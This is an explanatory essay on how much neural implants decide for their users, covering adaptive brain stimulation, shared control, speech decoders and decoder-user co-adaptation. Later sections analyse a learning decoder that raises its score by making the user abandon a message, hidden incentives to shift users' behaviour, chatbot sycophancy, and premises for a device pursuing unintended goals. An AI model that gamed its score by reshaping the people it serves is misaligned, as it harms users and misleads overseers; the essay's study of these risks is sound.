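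The device's measurements cause more trouble than its responses to them. Heartbeats and body movements leak into the recording, and the device tries to filter them out by averaging the signal and waiting before it reacts, but this doesn't always work. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients who used the commercial version of the two-threshold mode. It lists "artifact-related maladaptation" among the programming problems, meaning that the current sometimes changed in response to electrical noise instead of the disease. Even so, the patients' overall well-being improved on average, and six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, though all of the patients knew which mode they were using.

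### A year of adaptive stimulation at home

In the largest test so far, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Participants who tolerated both adaptive modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one were assessed in that one. The team evaluated 40 people in the two-threshold mode and 35 in the single-threshold mode. Participants could then keep their preferred mode for another ten months.

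The main measure was good time, the number of hours a day when patients recorded in their diaries that symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. Participants met the goal if they lost less than two hours of good time a day compared with continuous stimulation, so someone who lost an hour and a half every day would have passed. The investigators chose the two-hour threshold after the fact. In the two-threshold mode 91% of participants met the goal, and in the single-threshold mode 79% did. This is good evidence that adaptive stimulation was not much worse for most of these patients, but weaker evidence that it was better. In a conference abstract on the same trial, Bronte-Stewart reported an average gain of 1.4 hours a day in the two-threshold mode, which was statistically significant, and 0.6 hours in the other. Results varied widely in both modes, with standard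 deviations of 3 hours or more.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* reports 60 adverse events related to stimulation while clinicians were setting up and adjusting the devices. Clinicians resolved 59 of them by reprogramming the devices, and the other was a case of insomnia that did not much disturb the patient's life. There were no serious device-related events during the ten unattended months that followed, partly because clinicians had spent the preceding weeks finding settings that each patient could tolerate. The results do not cover patients for whom the method is unsuitable, since 15 of the 68 left during enrolment, most of them because they failed the screening.

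Adaptive stimulation has recently become commercially available. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the Percept as a stimulator in clinical use with FDA clearance and an adaptive function, and the eight patients above used a version that was already on sale. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) still lists adaptive stimulation as investigational in the United States, but that appears to be out of date.

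### Seizures and footsteps

Responsive stimulation for epilepsy is older and better established. The implant monitors electrical activity at the surface of the brain, and when it detects a pattern that tends to precede or begin a seizure, it sends brief pulses to the place where the patient's seizures start. Lu and Miao put the delay between detection and pulse at 100 to 500 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each pulse in that time, so the device has to act without a command. They report that in a group of 324 patients, the median reduction in seizures after three years was 82%, and 41% of patients had at least 90% fewer seizures than before.

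An experimental brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease changes its current with each step the patient takes. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* because walking often stays difficult under continuous stimulation. They recorded brain signals from five patients as they walked, and a computer searched every recording site and frequency band for the signal that best indicated when the leg on the opposite side of the body was swinging forward. The best signal differed between patients and even between the two halves of one patient's brain. The researchers then loaded a simple classifier into each stimulator, which raised the current from half the usual level to the full level during each swing.

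Three of the patients tried this at home for eight to ten days at a time in a double-blind comparison with continuous stimulation. They fell less often with the adaptive setting and had no adverse events, but a trial this small shows only that the method is feasible. The classifier sometimes registered a leg swing as shorter or longer than it was, and it occasionally detected a step when the patient was seated and moving an arm or a leg.

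A stimulator that changes its current with each step does so several thousand times in an hour's walk without anyone approving each change, but this brings it no closer to choosing its own goal. The search found a signal that the researchers had not specified in advance, but they had specified its purpose. How often a device acts on its own is a poor guide to how much it decides, and all three stimulators belong on the operational level.

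### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The thresholds in these devices come from a clinician or from a fit to labelled recordings. Reinforcement learning could replace them with a rule that a program learns by trial and reward. Most work of this kind has used computer models of the brain. Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained their controller on a model of the basal ganglia. The "in vivo" in the title refers to the controller's use of brain signals that doctors could measure in a living patient.

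At least one such controller has treated patients. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease*, tested theirs on four people at Duke University Medical Center, with a stimulator that Medtronic supplies only for research. Every two seconds the stimulator sent its latest reading to a tablet computer. The controller took the last ten readings, which cover 20 seconds, and selected a current *a* between 0 (off) and 1 (the full strength that the patient's clinician had chosen for continuous stimulation). During training, each choice earned this reward:

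R = −0.3a if beta power is then below a threshold

R = −1 − 0.3a if it is not

Full current with the rhythm under control scores −0.3. No current scores 0 if the rhythm is under control anyway and −1 if it is not. If only the next step counts, full current is therefore better than none when it raises the chance of controlling the rhythm by more than 30 percentage points. The controller balances two objectives, reducing the rhythm and saving battery, but Gao and colleagues fixed the trade-off between them at 0.3. The controller only works out which current best serves the combined objective, which is a choice of means and not strategic autonomy.

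The researchers trained the controllers offline. The first data came from a controller that picked currents at random above a safe minimum. After each monthly visit, the researchers used the stored recordings to train new controllers or adjust the best old ones, and they estimated how each would perform before testing it on a patient. At the next visit, they tried two to four of the candidates in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes.

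The reward left out three things that matter to a patient: how fast they could open and close a hand, how much they trembled, and how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 10. These were measured only once, at the end of a session, so there was too little data to train on. A controller could therefore earn a good reward while the patient felt worse. To help catch such controllers, Gao and colleagues used these measurements as well as the reward when they estimated which controllers were worth testing.

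In most comparisons, the patients did about as well as they did on continuous stimulation, and the stimulator used significantly less energy. But the study had only four participants, so failing to find a difference in symptoms is weak evidence that there is none. The learned controllers ran for about 15 hours in total, all in the clinic, and are far from being an approved product. Neither of the approved brain and spinal implants in Lu and Miao's comparison uses reinforcement learning. They describe the seizure stimulator as triggered by a threshold, and a spinal stimulator for chronic pain as adjusting its output by a standard feedback formula.

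### Shared control of a cursor or an arm

Moving a robotic arm to a cup with a noisy decoder is slow, but a computer with a camera could easily complete the last part of the movement if the cup were identified as the user's target. In shared control, the software estimates what the user is trying to reach and adds its own command to the user's.

Suppose the camera has located a cup and a phone, and the software starts by giving each a 0.5 probability of being the user's target. The user then moves the arm for a second in a way that is three times as likely if the target is the cup as if it is the phone. The odds are now 3 to 1 in favor of the cup, a probability of 0.75. After another second of similar movement, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 0.90.

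Next comes the blending. In the scheme known from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A policy-blending formalism for shared control*, the arm receives a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × software's command

The weight α on the software's command runs from 0 to 1 and usually grows with the software's confidence. Suppose the cup is straight ahead. The decoder's output would move the arm 6 centimetres a second to the left and 8 forward, and the software's command would move it 10 forward. With α at 0.25, the arm moves 4.5 to the left and 8.5 forward, so the user is still steering. With α at 0.9, it moves 0.6 to the left and 9.8 forward, almost straight at the cup.

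If the leftward movement was noise in the decoder, the software's correction helps the user. But if the user wanted to reach around the cup for something the camera had not recognised, the arm goes to the cup anyway. Stopping it by steering alone would be nearly impossible, because at this setting the user would have to command 90 centimetres a second backwards just to cancel the software's contribution. A system like this needs another way for the user to stop the assistance.

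Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, built one assistant of this sort for a cursor and another for a robotic arm. None of their participants had an implant, so the researchers recorded brain activity through the scalp, from healthy volunteers and one person with paralysis. With the assistants, the participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the unassisted rate and could use the arm to move blocks to set positions, which was impossible without help. Scalp recordings are much poorer than those from inside the skull, so the software had a lot to add, and a person with a good implant would probably gain less. *NI-ACT* (2026), which proposes a brain interface for robotic manipulation, cites several other systems that combine brain control with camera-guided arms.

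Where shared control belongs on Richter's scale depends on α and on the probabilities the software assigns to the targets. The designers supply a list of possible targets, and the user has one of them in mind, or perhaps none. While α is small, the software helps with how to reach the target. But suppose it has learned that this user reaches for the cup nine times out of ten, and so starts with a probability of 0.9 for the cup. The user then makes a movement that is three times as likely if the target is the phone. The odds for the cup fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, but its probability is still 0.75, so the software steers the arm towards the cup. The software is acting on a reasonable guess about what the user wants, but if that guess carries enough weight, the effect on the user is much the same as if the software had ranked the targets itself. This is about as close as current movement interfaces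 come to strategic autonomy.

### Language models in speech implants

The same arithmetic is at work in many speech implants, where a wrong guess is harder to see. The decoder estimates which speech sounds the user is attempting at each moment. Different words can fit the same uncertain sounds, so the software lists candidate sentences and gives each a score:

score = P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence)

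The score for each candidate sentence has two factors. The first is how probable the recorded brain signals would be if the user had attempted that sentence. The second is the sentence's probability according to a language model, a program trained on text to estimate how probable a sequence of words is. The implant prints or speaks the candidate with the highest score.

A patient might try to say "I can breathe", with the recording favouring "can" over "can't" by 0.6 to 0.4. If the language model rates "I can't breathe" as five times as probable as "I can breathe", because people seldom say that they can, multiplying the probabilities gives "can" a score of 0.6 and "can't" a score of 2.0. The device then says that the patient can't breathe. This error would bring a nurse unnecessarily, but a patient with an unusual request could fare worse, because a language model is most likely to override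 requests that nobody would expect.

Without a language model, the error might have come out as a half-formed word, which the nurse would have queried, but the model produced a well-formed sentence. He, Siok and Wang (2026) write in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that language models reduce error rates and make the output more coherent, but raise the question of "who said what". The usual measure, the share of words that come out wrong, doesn't help much with this question, because it counts a harmless slip and a reversal of meaning as one wrong word each.

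Error rates also depend on how predictable the test sentences are. He and colleagues list a 2020 decoder that got only about 3% of words wrong for its best participant, even without a separate language model. But the participant was reading from a fixed set of 50 sentences, and the decoder had trained on other readings of the same sentences. Such a test can't measure how the decoder would handle a sentence it wasn't trained on.

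Selecting among candidate words is operational autonomy, because the language model is a fallible means to the designers' objective of outputting what the user meant. Drafting whole replies is different because the software proposes what to say as well as how to say it. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak and who uses the implant with Grok, a chatbot that suggests and drafts replies. With its help, he converses at a normal speed. He still decides whether to use a draft, so the final choice of ends is his, but he chooses among options he did not write.

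Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, fears that a chatbot that mediates everything a person says would gradually shape how that person thinks. That is plausible, but one volunteer's use of the software is not enough to establish whether it happens. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, calls the arrangement an "interesting dial" between agency and speed. Favouring speed may be the better way to take part in a conversation for somebody who would otherwise need minutes to produce a sentence. But a user in a hurry will tend to accept a draft that is nearly right, and listeners cannot tell that it differs from what the user meant.

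### The piano that played itself

Nancy Smith was paralysed from the neck down after a car crash in 2008. Years later she received a brain implant in a clinical trial at the California Institute of Technology. When she imagined playing a keyboard on a screen, software turned her brain activity into notes, and she could play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But according to Scientific American, she felt that the keys "just automatically hit themselves", as if the piano knew the tune.

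Smith had electrodes in her motor cortex and in her posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. The software had trained on her brain signals while she imagined playing. According to Richard Andersen, the neuroscientist who led the trial, it could detect her intention to play a note hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it, so the note had already sounded by the time she tried.

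One way to tell whether the device chose an end is to ask what would have happened if Smith had changed her mind and imagined a different tune. If the keys had carried on with "Twinkle, Twinkle" instead of following her, the software would have been completing a stored melody, much as a language model completes a sentence. Andersen's account suggests that the keys would have followed her, because the software decoded her plans early and nothing in his account suggests that it contained a model of melodies. So the device only carried out an end that Smith had chosen, and it hardly even selected the means.

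Her experience was still a real effect of the device, even if she was mistaken about the cause. Burwell and colleagues cite experiments by Vlek and colleagues in which users made the opposite mistake, claiming actions they had not caused. A user's sense of having caused an action can therefore be wrong in either direction, and clinicians should not treat it as a test of what the software did.

However, a device that detects a plan early and acts on it leaves the user no time to drop the plan before attempting it. With a piano the result is a wrong note, but with a wheelchair or a message to a relative the consequences could be much worse. The device would still be pursuing a goal the user had, but one the user might have abandoned given another third of a second.

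Synchron, a New York company whose implant lets people select items on a screen, says it can detect a brain signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong item, and slightly before the user notices the mistake. The company has not published this work. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, says the system could use the signal to correct mistakes automatically, and acknowledges that it would then be acting on the user's behalf. Cancelling a selection would be a fairly modest step, but replacing it would require the software to guess what the user had wanted, which would raise all the difficulties of shared control again.

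### A mood stimulator at a funeral

Schönau and colleagues imagine a patient, Cora, whose stimulator suppresses her grief at a funeral. Richter thinks the stimulator makes a strategic decision when it does this. A simple version of the device exists. Lu and Miao describe one patient with severe depression whose implant monitored a fast rhythm in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and stimulated another part of the brain when that rhythm crossed a threshold set for that patient. The depression lifted quickly and did not return. One case doesn't show how often the method works, but it does show that a mood stimulator can follow a rule as simple as the one in a Parkinson's implant. A threshold on one signal gives the device no information about why a person is sad.

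If Cora's stimulator works like that, its designers and her psychiatrist, not the device, chose its goal of suppressing a certain pattern of activity. The device pursued that goal at the funeral, a situation none of them had considered. Richter is right that this involves much more than a dose, because whether a person should mourn is a question about how she wants to live, and an electrical threshold determined the outcome that afternoon. But nobody, including the device, weighed mourning against feeling well. The fault lies in the objective, which was a reasonable proxy for depression on ordinary days but didn't suit a funeral.

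Cora's stimulator went wrong because it had too little information, not too much discretion, so the remedy is not simply to give it less discretion. An engineer might instead give it more information, such as access to her calendar, and let it decide when sadness is appropriate. That device might respond more appropriately at a funeral, but it would be strategically autonomous in the full sense, because it would be deciding whether relief or grief should come first. The alternative is to leave the stimulator as it is and give Cora a switch. This keeps the decision with her, but she has to want to use the switch, and she may see no reason to when the stimulator has just made her cheerful.

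## When the decoder and the user learn from each other

A stimulator such as Cora's changes its user directly. The user of a recording-only interface also changes, by learning to operate it. Sorrell and colleagues describe a precursor of today's devices, a 1969 experiment in which monkeys learned to make single neurons in the motor cortex fire faster when Fetz rewarded them with food for doing so. A person who practises moving a cursor with an implant learns something similar over days, usually without knowing how they do it. If the decoder refits itself over the same days, the user and the decoder each adapt to the other while the other is changing, which is called co-adaptation.

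Letting the decoder and the user learn from each other usually helps. But they can adapt to each other in a way where the decoder scores well and the device still works poorly for the user. This can happen even if nothing in the device has a goal.

### Two learners and one cursor

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, treats the user and the decoder as two players in a game, each with a cost to reduce. In the simplest version there is a target at position τ on a line. The user responds with neural activity Eτ, where E is how strongly they react to the target. The decoder multiplies that activity by its own number, D, so the cursor lands at DEτ. The two costs are:

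user's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λ_E E²

decoder's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λ_D D²

Both contain the squared distance between cursor and target. Each also contains a penalty for effort, which for the user means strong neural activity and for the decoder means large weights. The numbers λ_E and λ_D set how heavily effort counts. After each target, both players take a step downhill on their own cost:

E_new = E − α_E × (slope of the user's cost as E changes)

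D_new = D − α_D × (slope of the decoder's cost as D changes)

The learning rates α_E and α_D set the step sizes. The user's cost function includes D and the decoder's includes E, so the best step for each depends on what the other is doing.

Suppose the target is at 1, E is 0.5 and D is 1, so the cursor stops halfway. The user could fix this by doubling E, or the decoder could fix it by doubling D. If both do so at once, the cursor lands at 2 and the error doubles. Small steps avoid the problem. With both learning rates at 0.1, and ignoring the penalties, E rises to 0.60 and D to 1.05, the cursor lands at 0.63, and further steps bring it closer. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* cites models in which co-adaptive systems become unstable when the two learning rates are poorly matched. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric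 control system* found a related trade-off in simulations of an interface that reads muscles. Adaptation was slow and incomplete when the machine adapted gently, but strong adaptation by the machine amplified noise.

The penalties also affect how the work is divided between the user and the decoder. If both penalties are 0.01, E and D settle at about 0.995 each, and the cursor gets 99% of the way to the target. If only the decoder's penalty rises to 0.04, E settles at 1.4 and D at 0.7. The cursor still gets 98% of the way, but the user reacts about 40% more strongly to every target. Somebody watching only the cursor would hardly notice that the user was doing more of the work.

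Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested the model on 14 people who steered a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles (*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*). Sixty-four electrodes recorded the muscles, and the decoder refitted itself every 20 seconds, according to *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article on the research blog of the telecoms company Orange. When the decoder adapted too fast, people performed worse and changed their strategies less. In her thesis, Madduri reports that the decoder's effort penalty influenced how much effort people made without changing their performance, as the model had predicted. This is good evidence that a decoder's settings can alter the user's behaviour without affecting performance, although the study used signals from arm muscles rather than the brain.

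Exactly what changed in these people is less certain. The researchers could not observe E, so they estimated it by fitting a straight line between what a person saw on the screen and what the muscles did. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that this estimate also depends on where the cursor has been, which depends on the decoder. Suppose someone tenses a muscle by one unit for each centimetre of error, up to a maximum of five. With a poor decoder, the cursor is typically 10 centimetres off and the estimate is 0.5 units per centimetre. With a better decoder, the cursor is typically 4 centimetres off and the estimate doubles to 1, even though the person still responds to error in the same way.

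Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite mistake, in which a user's strategy varies but the estimate stays the same because the variations cancel out within each stretch of data. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice, so the more likely error is seeing a change in strategy that didn't happen. The objection weakens any claim about what the person learned, but it doesn't undermine the main result that a different penalty led the person and the machine, together, to behave differently.

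### What the brain learns from an adapting decoder

Recordings from neurons give a more direct view. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, by Ganguly and Carmena, describes two animals that used a fixed decoder, a natural comparison for one that adapts. On the first day, the researchers fitted a linear decoder that related motor cortex activity to elbow and shoulder angles. They then left it unchanged and recorded the same neurons for days. With practice, the animals learned to move the cursor along consistent paths, and the relation between neurons and movement settled into a stable pattern that neuroscientists call a cortical map.

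According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, retraining the whole decoder every day disrupts learning, whereas occasional adjustment produces much the same signs of skill as a fixed decoder. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014) studied this more moderate approach in monkeys in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*. They adapted the decoder at first to give the animals usable control, and later to compensate for changes in the recordings. They reported that the animals improved and retained the skill, and that the networks that control natural movement interfered with it less. The timing of the neurons' activity also changed as the animals learned. So the brain learned alongside the decoder, and the way the decoder adapted shaped which pattern of activity the brain learned.

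Later work found that this pattern can differ from the one a fixed decoder produces. In *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, Rajeswaran, Payeur and colleagues (2024, preprint revised April 2025) followed monkeys practising over days with a decoder that adapted to improve or maintain their performance. Over time, fewer neurons carried the information relevant to the task, which did not happen with fixed decoders. In *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, Rajeswaran (2026) links this to credit assignment, which is how the brain works out which of its activity led to which result. A decoder that removes errors also removes some of the evidence the brain would use to do this.

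It is unclear whether that harms the user. If an electrode shifts away from one of ten neurons that contribute equally, the user loses a tenth of the signal, but if two neurons carry nearly all of it, losing one removes about half. But skills that rely on fewer neurons may also be more efficient, and the monkeys' performance gives no reason to think that the change hurt them.

Adaptation clearly helped in the one person for whom there is a comparable experiment, the man whose decoder researchers at first reset every day. Freeman (2020), in *Stable recordings enable ‘plug-and-play’ control of brain–computer interface*, reports that the man's control kept improving over many days when researchers began each session with the previous day's weights. When they reset the decoder after several weeks, he quickly produced the same brain activity as before and in effect trained the decoder back to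 its former state. He later used it for 44 days without retraining and with no decline, and he learned to click a virtual button without losing control of the cursor. Because the daily resets came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Learning from the brain's error signals

The refitting methods described so far require a known or guessed target for the user's movement, but reinforcement learning requires only a score for each output. *Kernel Temporal Differences for Neural Decoding* describes an experiment in which a marmoset, a small monkey, controlled a robot arm that could reach to either of two places. The decoder chose the direction from the animal's neural activity. When the arm reached the assigned target, the monkey received food and the decoder received a positive score.

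A simple version of such learning gives each combination of brain pattern and output a value, and nudges that value towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If a value is 0.5 and α = 0.1, a reward of +1 raises it to 0.55 and a reward of −1 lowers it to 0.35. When the same brain pattern recurs, the decoder selects the output with the highest value.

At home nobody assigns a target, so the reward has to come from another source, which could be the user's own brain. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error potential, within a fraction of a second. A second program can detect this response and give the decoder −1 when it appears and +1 when it does not. The idea dates back to at least 2012, when *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* cited work on adapting neuroprostheses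 with "neuronal evaluation signals".

This arrangement spares the user from pressing a "wrong" button after every error, but it trains the decoder on the user's reactions. Suppose the decoder is right 85% of the time, and the error detector catches 80% of the mistakes and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct outputs. The detector then correctly flags 12% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 8.5%, so the decoder appears to be right 79.5% of the time. Some months later, the user is tired, or expects so little of the device that mistakes no longer surprise them, and the detector catches only 40% of the mistakes. The decoder's apparent accuracy rises to 85.5%, though its actual accuracy is still 85%.

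### A better score and a lost message

A human who corrected every mistake would get rid of the faulty detector, but a decoder with perfect corrections can still improve its score at the user's expense. Suppose a speech implant can produce two messages. A is "that's fine" and B is "please stop". The user intends A 90% of the time and B 10%. An even-handed decoder follows the brain signals, which point to the right message 85% of the time for both, and it scores:

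0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 85%

A decoder that ignores the signals and always outputs A scores 90%.

Ordinary training can easily produce this decoder. The signals point to B in 22% of attempts. In 8.5% of all attempts they are right and the user means B, and in 13.5% they are wrong and the user means A. So when the signals point to B, the user still means A 61% of the time. A decoder trained to maximise the share of correct outputs will therefore output A every time. The language model that turned "can breathe" into "can't breathe" overrode the brain signals in the same way.

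The user then adapts by attempting B less and less, because every attempt comes out as A and somebody has to correct it. Eventually B makes up only 2% of attempts, and the score rises to 98% even though the user can no longer say B.

The device's accuracy rose by eight points only because the user stopped trying to send most of the B messages. At first the user attempted 100 messages a day, 90 of them A and 10 of them B, and the device got 90 right. Now the user attempts 90 As and about two Bs, and the device still gets 90 right.

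The loss is also harder to reverse now. When B made up 10% of attempts, better electrodes would have restored B once the signals were right more than 90% of the time. At 2%, the signals would have to be right more than 98% of the time, because the training data now make B look like something the user hardly ever wants to say.

No part of the system in this example has a goal. The procedure matched outputs to labels, and every label was correct. The problem is the score, which weights all attempts equally and omits those that nobody makes. A clinician would soon notice if one of only two messages were missing, but a rare word could disappear from a full vocabulary without anyone but the user noticing.

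### Side effect or incentive

The score rose because the user gave up on B, but that doesn't show that training favoured "always A" for that reason. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift may be welcome, as when a good collision warning makes drivers brake and the collisions it predicts don't happen.

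Krueger and colleagues distinguish the shift from the incentive to cause it. An incentive is present if causing the shift would improve the score. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if, with enough training and capacity, the learner would come to act on it more often than chance would explain. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it is too weak to work out how.

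The incentive is present in the example, since a user who has stopped attempting B is easier to predict. But the change in the user was a side effect of the decoder outputting A, the more likely message, at each separate attempt. The decoder would have done the same if the user had kept attempting B 10% of the time forever.

The result changes if the signals are better, say right 95% of the time for both messages. A procedure that scores each attempt separately will now follow the signals, because 95% beats 90%, and the user keeps B. But if the procedure compares scores over a whole month, and a user who only ever gets A gives up on B after ten days, "always A" scores 90% for ten days and 98% from then on. By day 27 its average has passed the even-handed decoder's 95%, and over 30 days it reaches 95.3%. It scores higher only because the user changed, and would score lower every month if the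 user could not change.

This is why it matters whether an objective spans many steps. Making a person more predictable reduces accuracy now in return for a later gain, so a myopic learner, one trained only on the immediate result, should not learn to do it.

It is hard in practice to make a learner myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A program that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages minus a half. A myopic learner should still defect, because defecting raises the current round's score. Simple myopic learners did defect.

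The researchers then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Although each learner was still myopic, the populations often ended up cooperating, especially when they were large and selection was frequent, because learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the best were copied. A myopic learner that used a common method called Q-learning, without any selection, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. It seldom switched, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and cooperation therefore coincided with good rewards.

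A company could build such a selection process without meaning to. If it compared versions of its decoder by average monthly accuracy and gave every patient the most accurate one, it would favour any version whose users had become easier to decode, for whatever reason. Gao and colleagues chose stimulator controllers in a somewhat similar way after each monthly visit. But their test sessions were probably too short to cause a lasting change in the patient, and they did not judge the controllers by reward alone.

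Krueger and colleagues tested small programs in artificial settings, with no brain signals or human users. In their largest experiment, a simulated news recommender changed its simulated readers' interests more under population-based training, and only learners that were already more than 60% accurate showed this extra effect. The researchers had built the readers so that recommendations would change their interests. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it does not benefit from the changes it caused. This worked well in the simple games but failed in the news simulation. An implant could hardly use it, because a decoder is fitted to one person's neurons.

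### The "neuroadaptive overfitting" argument

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay dated 3 September, applies a similar concern to interfaces in which AI completes sentences, smooths movements or adjusts stimulation. She calls the failure neuroadaptive overfitting, and defines it as a case in which, as the assistance adapts,

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P measures immediate performance, such as speed or how readily the user accepts suggestions. G is a lasting outcome that the user or clinician specified in advance, such as whether the text matches what the user meant. In rehabilitation, for example, a robot that does more of each movement lets a patient complete more exercises today but may give them less practice in moving. Nagarajan compares the problem to sycophancy in chatbots, where training on human approval can produce a system that is more pleasing but less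 truthful.

The definition also requires that the assistance change over repeated use in response to the user, and that the divergence come from the assistance and not just from decoding errors. If an engineer had set the two-message decoder to "always A" at the factory, that would be ordinary over-assistance. The decoder would fit Nagarajan's description if it had instead reached "always A" by refitting on the user's attempts, and B had then dropped out of use.

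To support parts of her hypothesis, Nagarajan cites the forearm study for the finding that a decoder can change its user's effort while performance stays nearly the same. She also cites a comparison of brain-controlled robots in which more automation reduced the workload, while sharing control better preserved reliability and the user's sense of agency, particularly when the decoding was uncertain. But her essay contains no new data, and she leaves open when, and under what conditions, more assistance starts to improve performance while undermining what the user ultimately values. Neuroadaptive overfitting is therefore a well-defined hypothesis about implants rather than an observed disorder.

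Her remedy, also a proposal, is a supervisory program that would choose between fast, guarded and slow assistance based on the strength of the neural evidence, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue and the goals that the user and clinician have set. Fast assistance would complete the word, guarded assistance might show alternatives, and slow assistance would ask for confirmation or leave the decision to the user.

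The two-message example shows roughly how much this might help. Suppose the device asks "did you mean B?" whenever the signals point to B, and the user can answer reliably with a blink. The device would ask in 22% of attempts. It would be wrong only when the user means B and the signals point to A, which happens in 1.5% of attempts, so it would score 98.5% with the user still attempting B as often as before. That is a higher score than "always A" gets, but the user would have to answer a question every four or five messages. The gain would be much smaller if the same unreliable decoder had to read the answer.

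The definition has two problems. First, G must be specified beforehand, and nobody can list every message a person may one day want to send. Second, a user may gladly accept a decline in G in exchange for speed, as the Neuralink volunteer whose chatbot drafts his replies may do, and the inequality does not account for this. Nagarajan herself says that some users may prefer speed or automation to fine control, so the user has to say which losses matter.

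### Telling a benefit from a harm

Changing the user is often the goal. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Sam Burden, who co-led the forearm study, on rehabilitation, where an interface might draw out a movement that a therapist could hardly explain in words. *A generic framework for adaptive EEG-based BCI training and operation* (2017) reviews experiments with scalp recordings in which some people who had no control at first performed better than chance after they and the decoder were trained together. These people would have had no working device if the decoder had not been allowed to adapt.

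Theorists disagree about how much co-adaptation can achieve. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its model's assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder used by someone who learns as well as possible. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) argues that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. The two results may be compatible, because nobody knows the best fixed decoder for a new patient in advance, and adaptation is one way to find a good one.

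So we can't infer harm from a change in the user, or benefit from a rising score. The easiest measurement to add is a prompted test. Once a month, someone asks the user to produce A fifty times and B fifty times, however often they have been using each one lately. The even-handed decoder gets 85% right and a decoder that always outputs A gets 50%, so the test immediately reveals that B has been lost, even if the user stopped trying to send it long ago.

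Mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, would also expose the problem. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* uses it to track co-adaptation and holds that, when learning is effective, the information about the user's intention should not fall on average. The device's messages each carry about 0.15 bits of this information with the even-handed decoder and none with "always A", because an output that never varies reveals nothing about what the user meant. The score rises from 85% to 90% to 98% even though this information is lost.

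Finding out what caused a change is harder. Nagarajan suggests running the same recorded brain signals through different kinds of assistance, so that any difference in the output must come from the assistance and not the decoder. But recorded signals cannot show how the user would have responded to a different device. Waggoner proposes testing this by adding small random changes to the decoder during use. Because the changes are random, the user's reactions to them reveal how the user is steering, independently of where the cursor was. Waggoner also recommends longer experiments with fewer resets, to separate passing reactions from lasting ones. Each random change makes the device slightly worse, which matters more for somebody who relies on the implant to call a nurse than for a volunteer who doesn't depend on the device.

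Reducing the assistance for a while is another useful test. If the user still performs well, they have learned the skill themselves, as the man who went 44 days without retraining evidently had. If performance collapses, the earlier results came from the software. That may be acceptable in a communication aid, but in rehabilitation it would mean the treatment had failed.

None of these tests can show whether a user who has stopped saying B still wants to say it, since the user may no longer need to. Finding out requires asking the user through a channel other than the decoder, such as a blink or an eye movement, for as long as the user has one. Otherwise, someone who can speak only through the implant would have to use the decoder to report that it no longer lets them say something.

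## Could a decoder come to have goals of its own?

The decoder that always output "that's fine" deprived its user of half her vocabulary, but it had no goal. People who worry about an autonomous implant usually mean a device that pursues an outcome and finds another way to reach it when someone blocks the first. An argument that present implants could lead to such a device needs four premises.

1. The device keeps learning from the outcomes of what it does.
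2. Its objective rewards effects that unfold over time.
3. Its model can represent how its outputs affect the user and the people who adjust it.
4. Training favours using that representation to pursue an outcome the designers did not intend.

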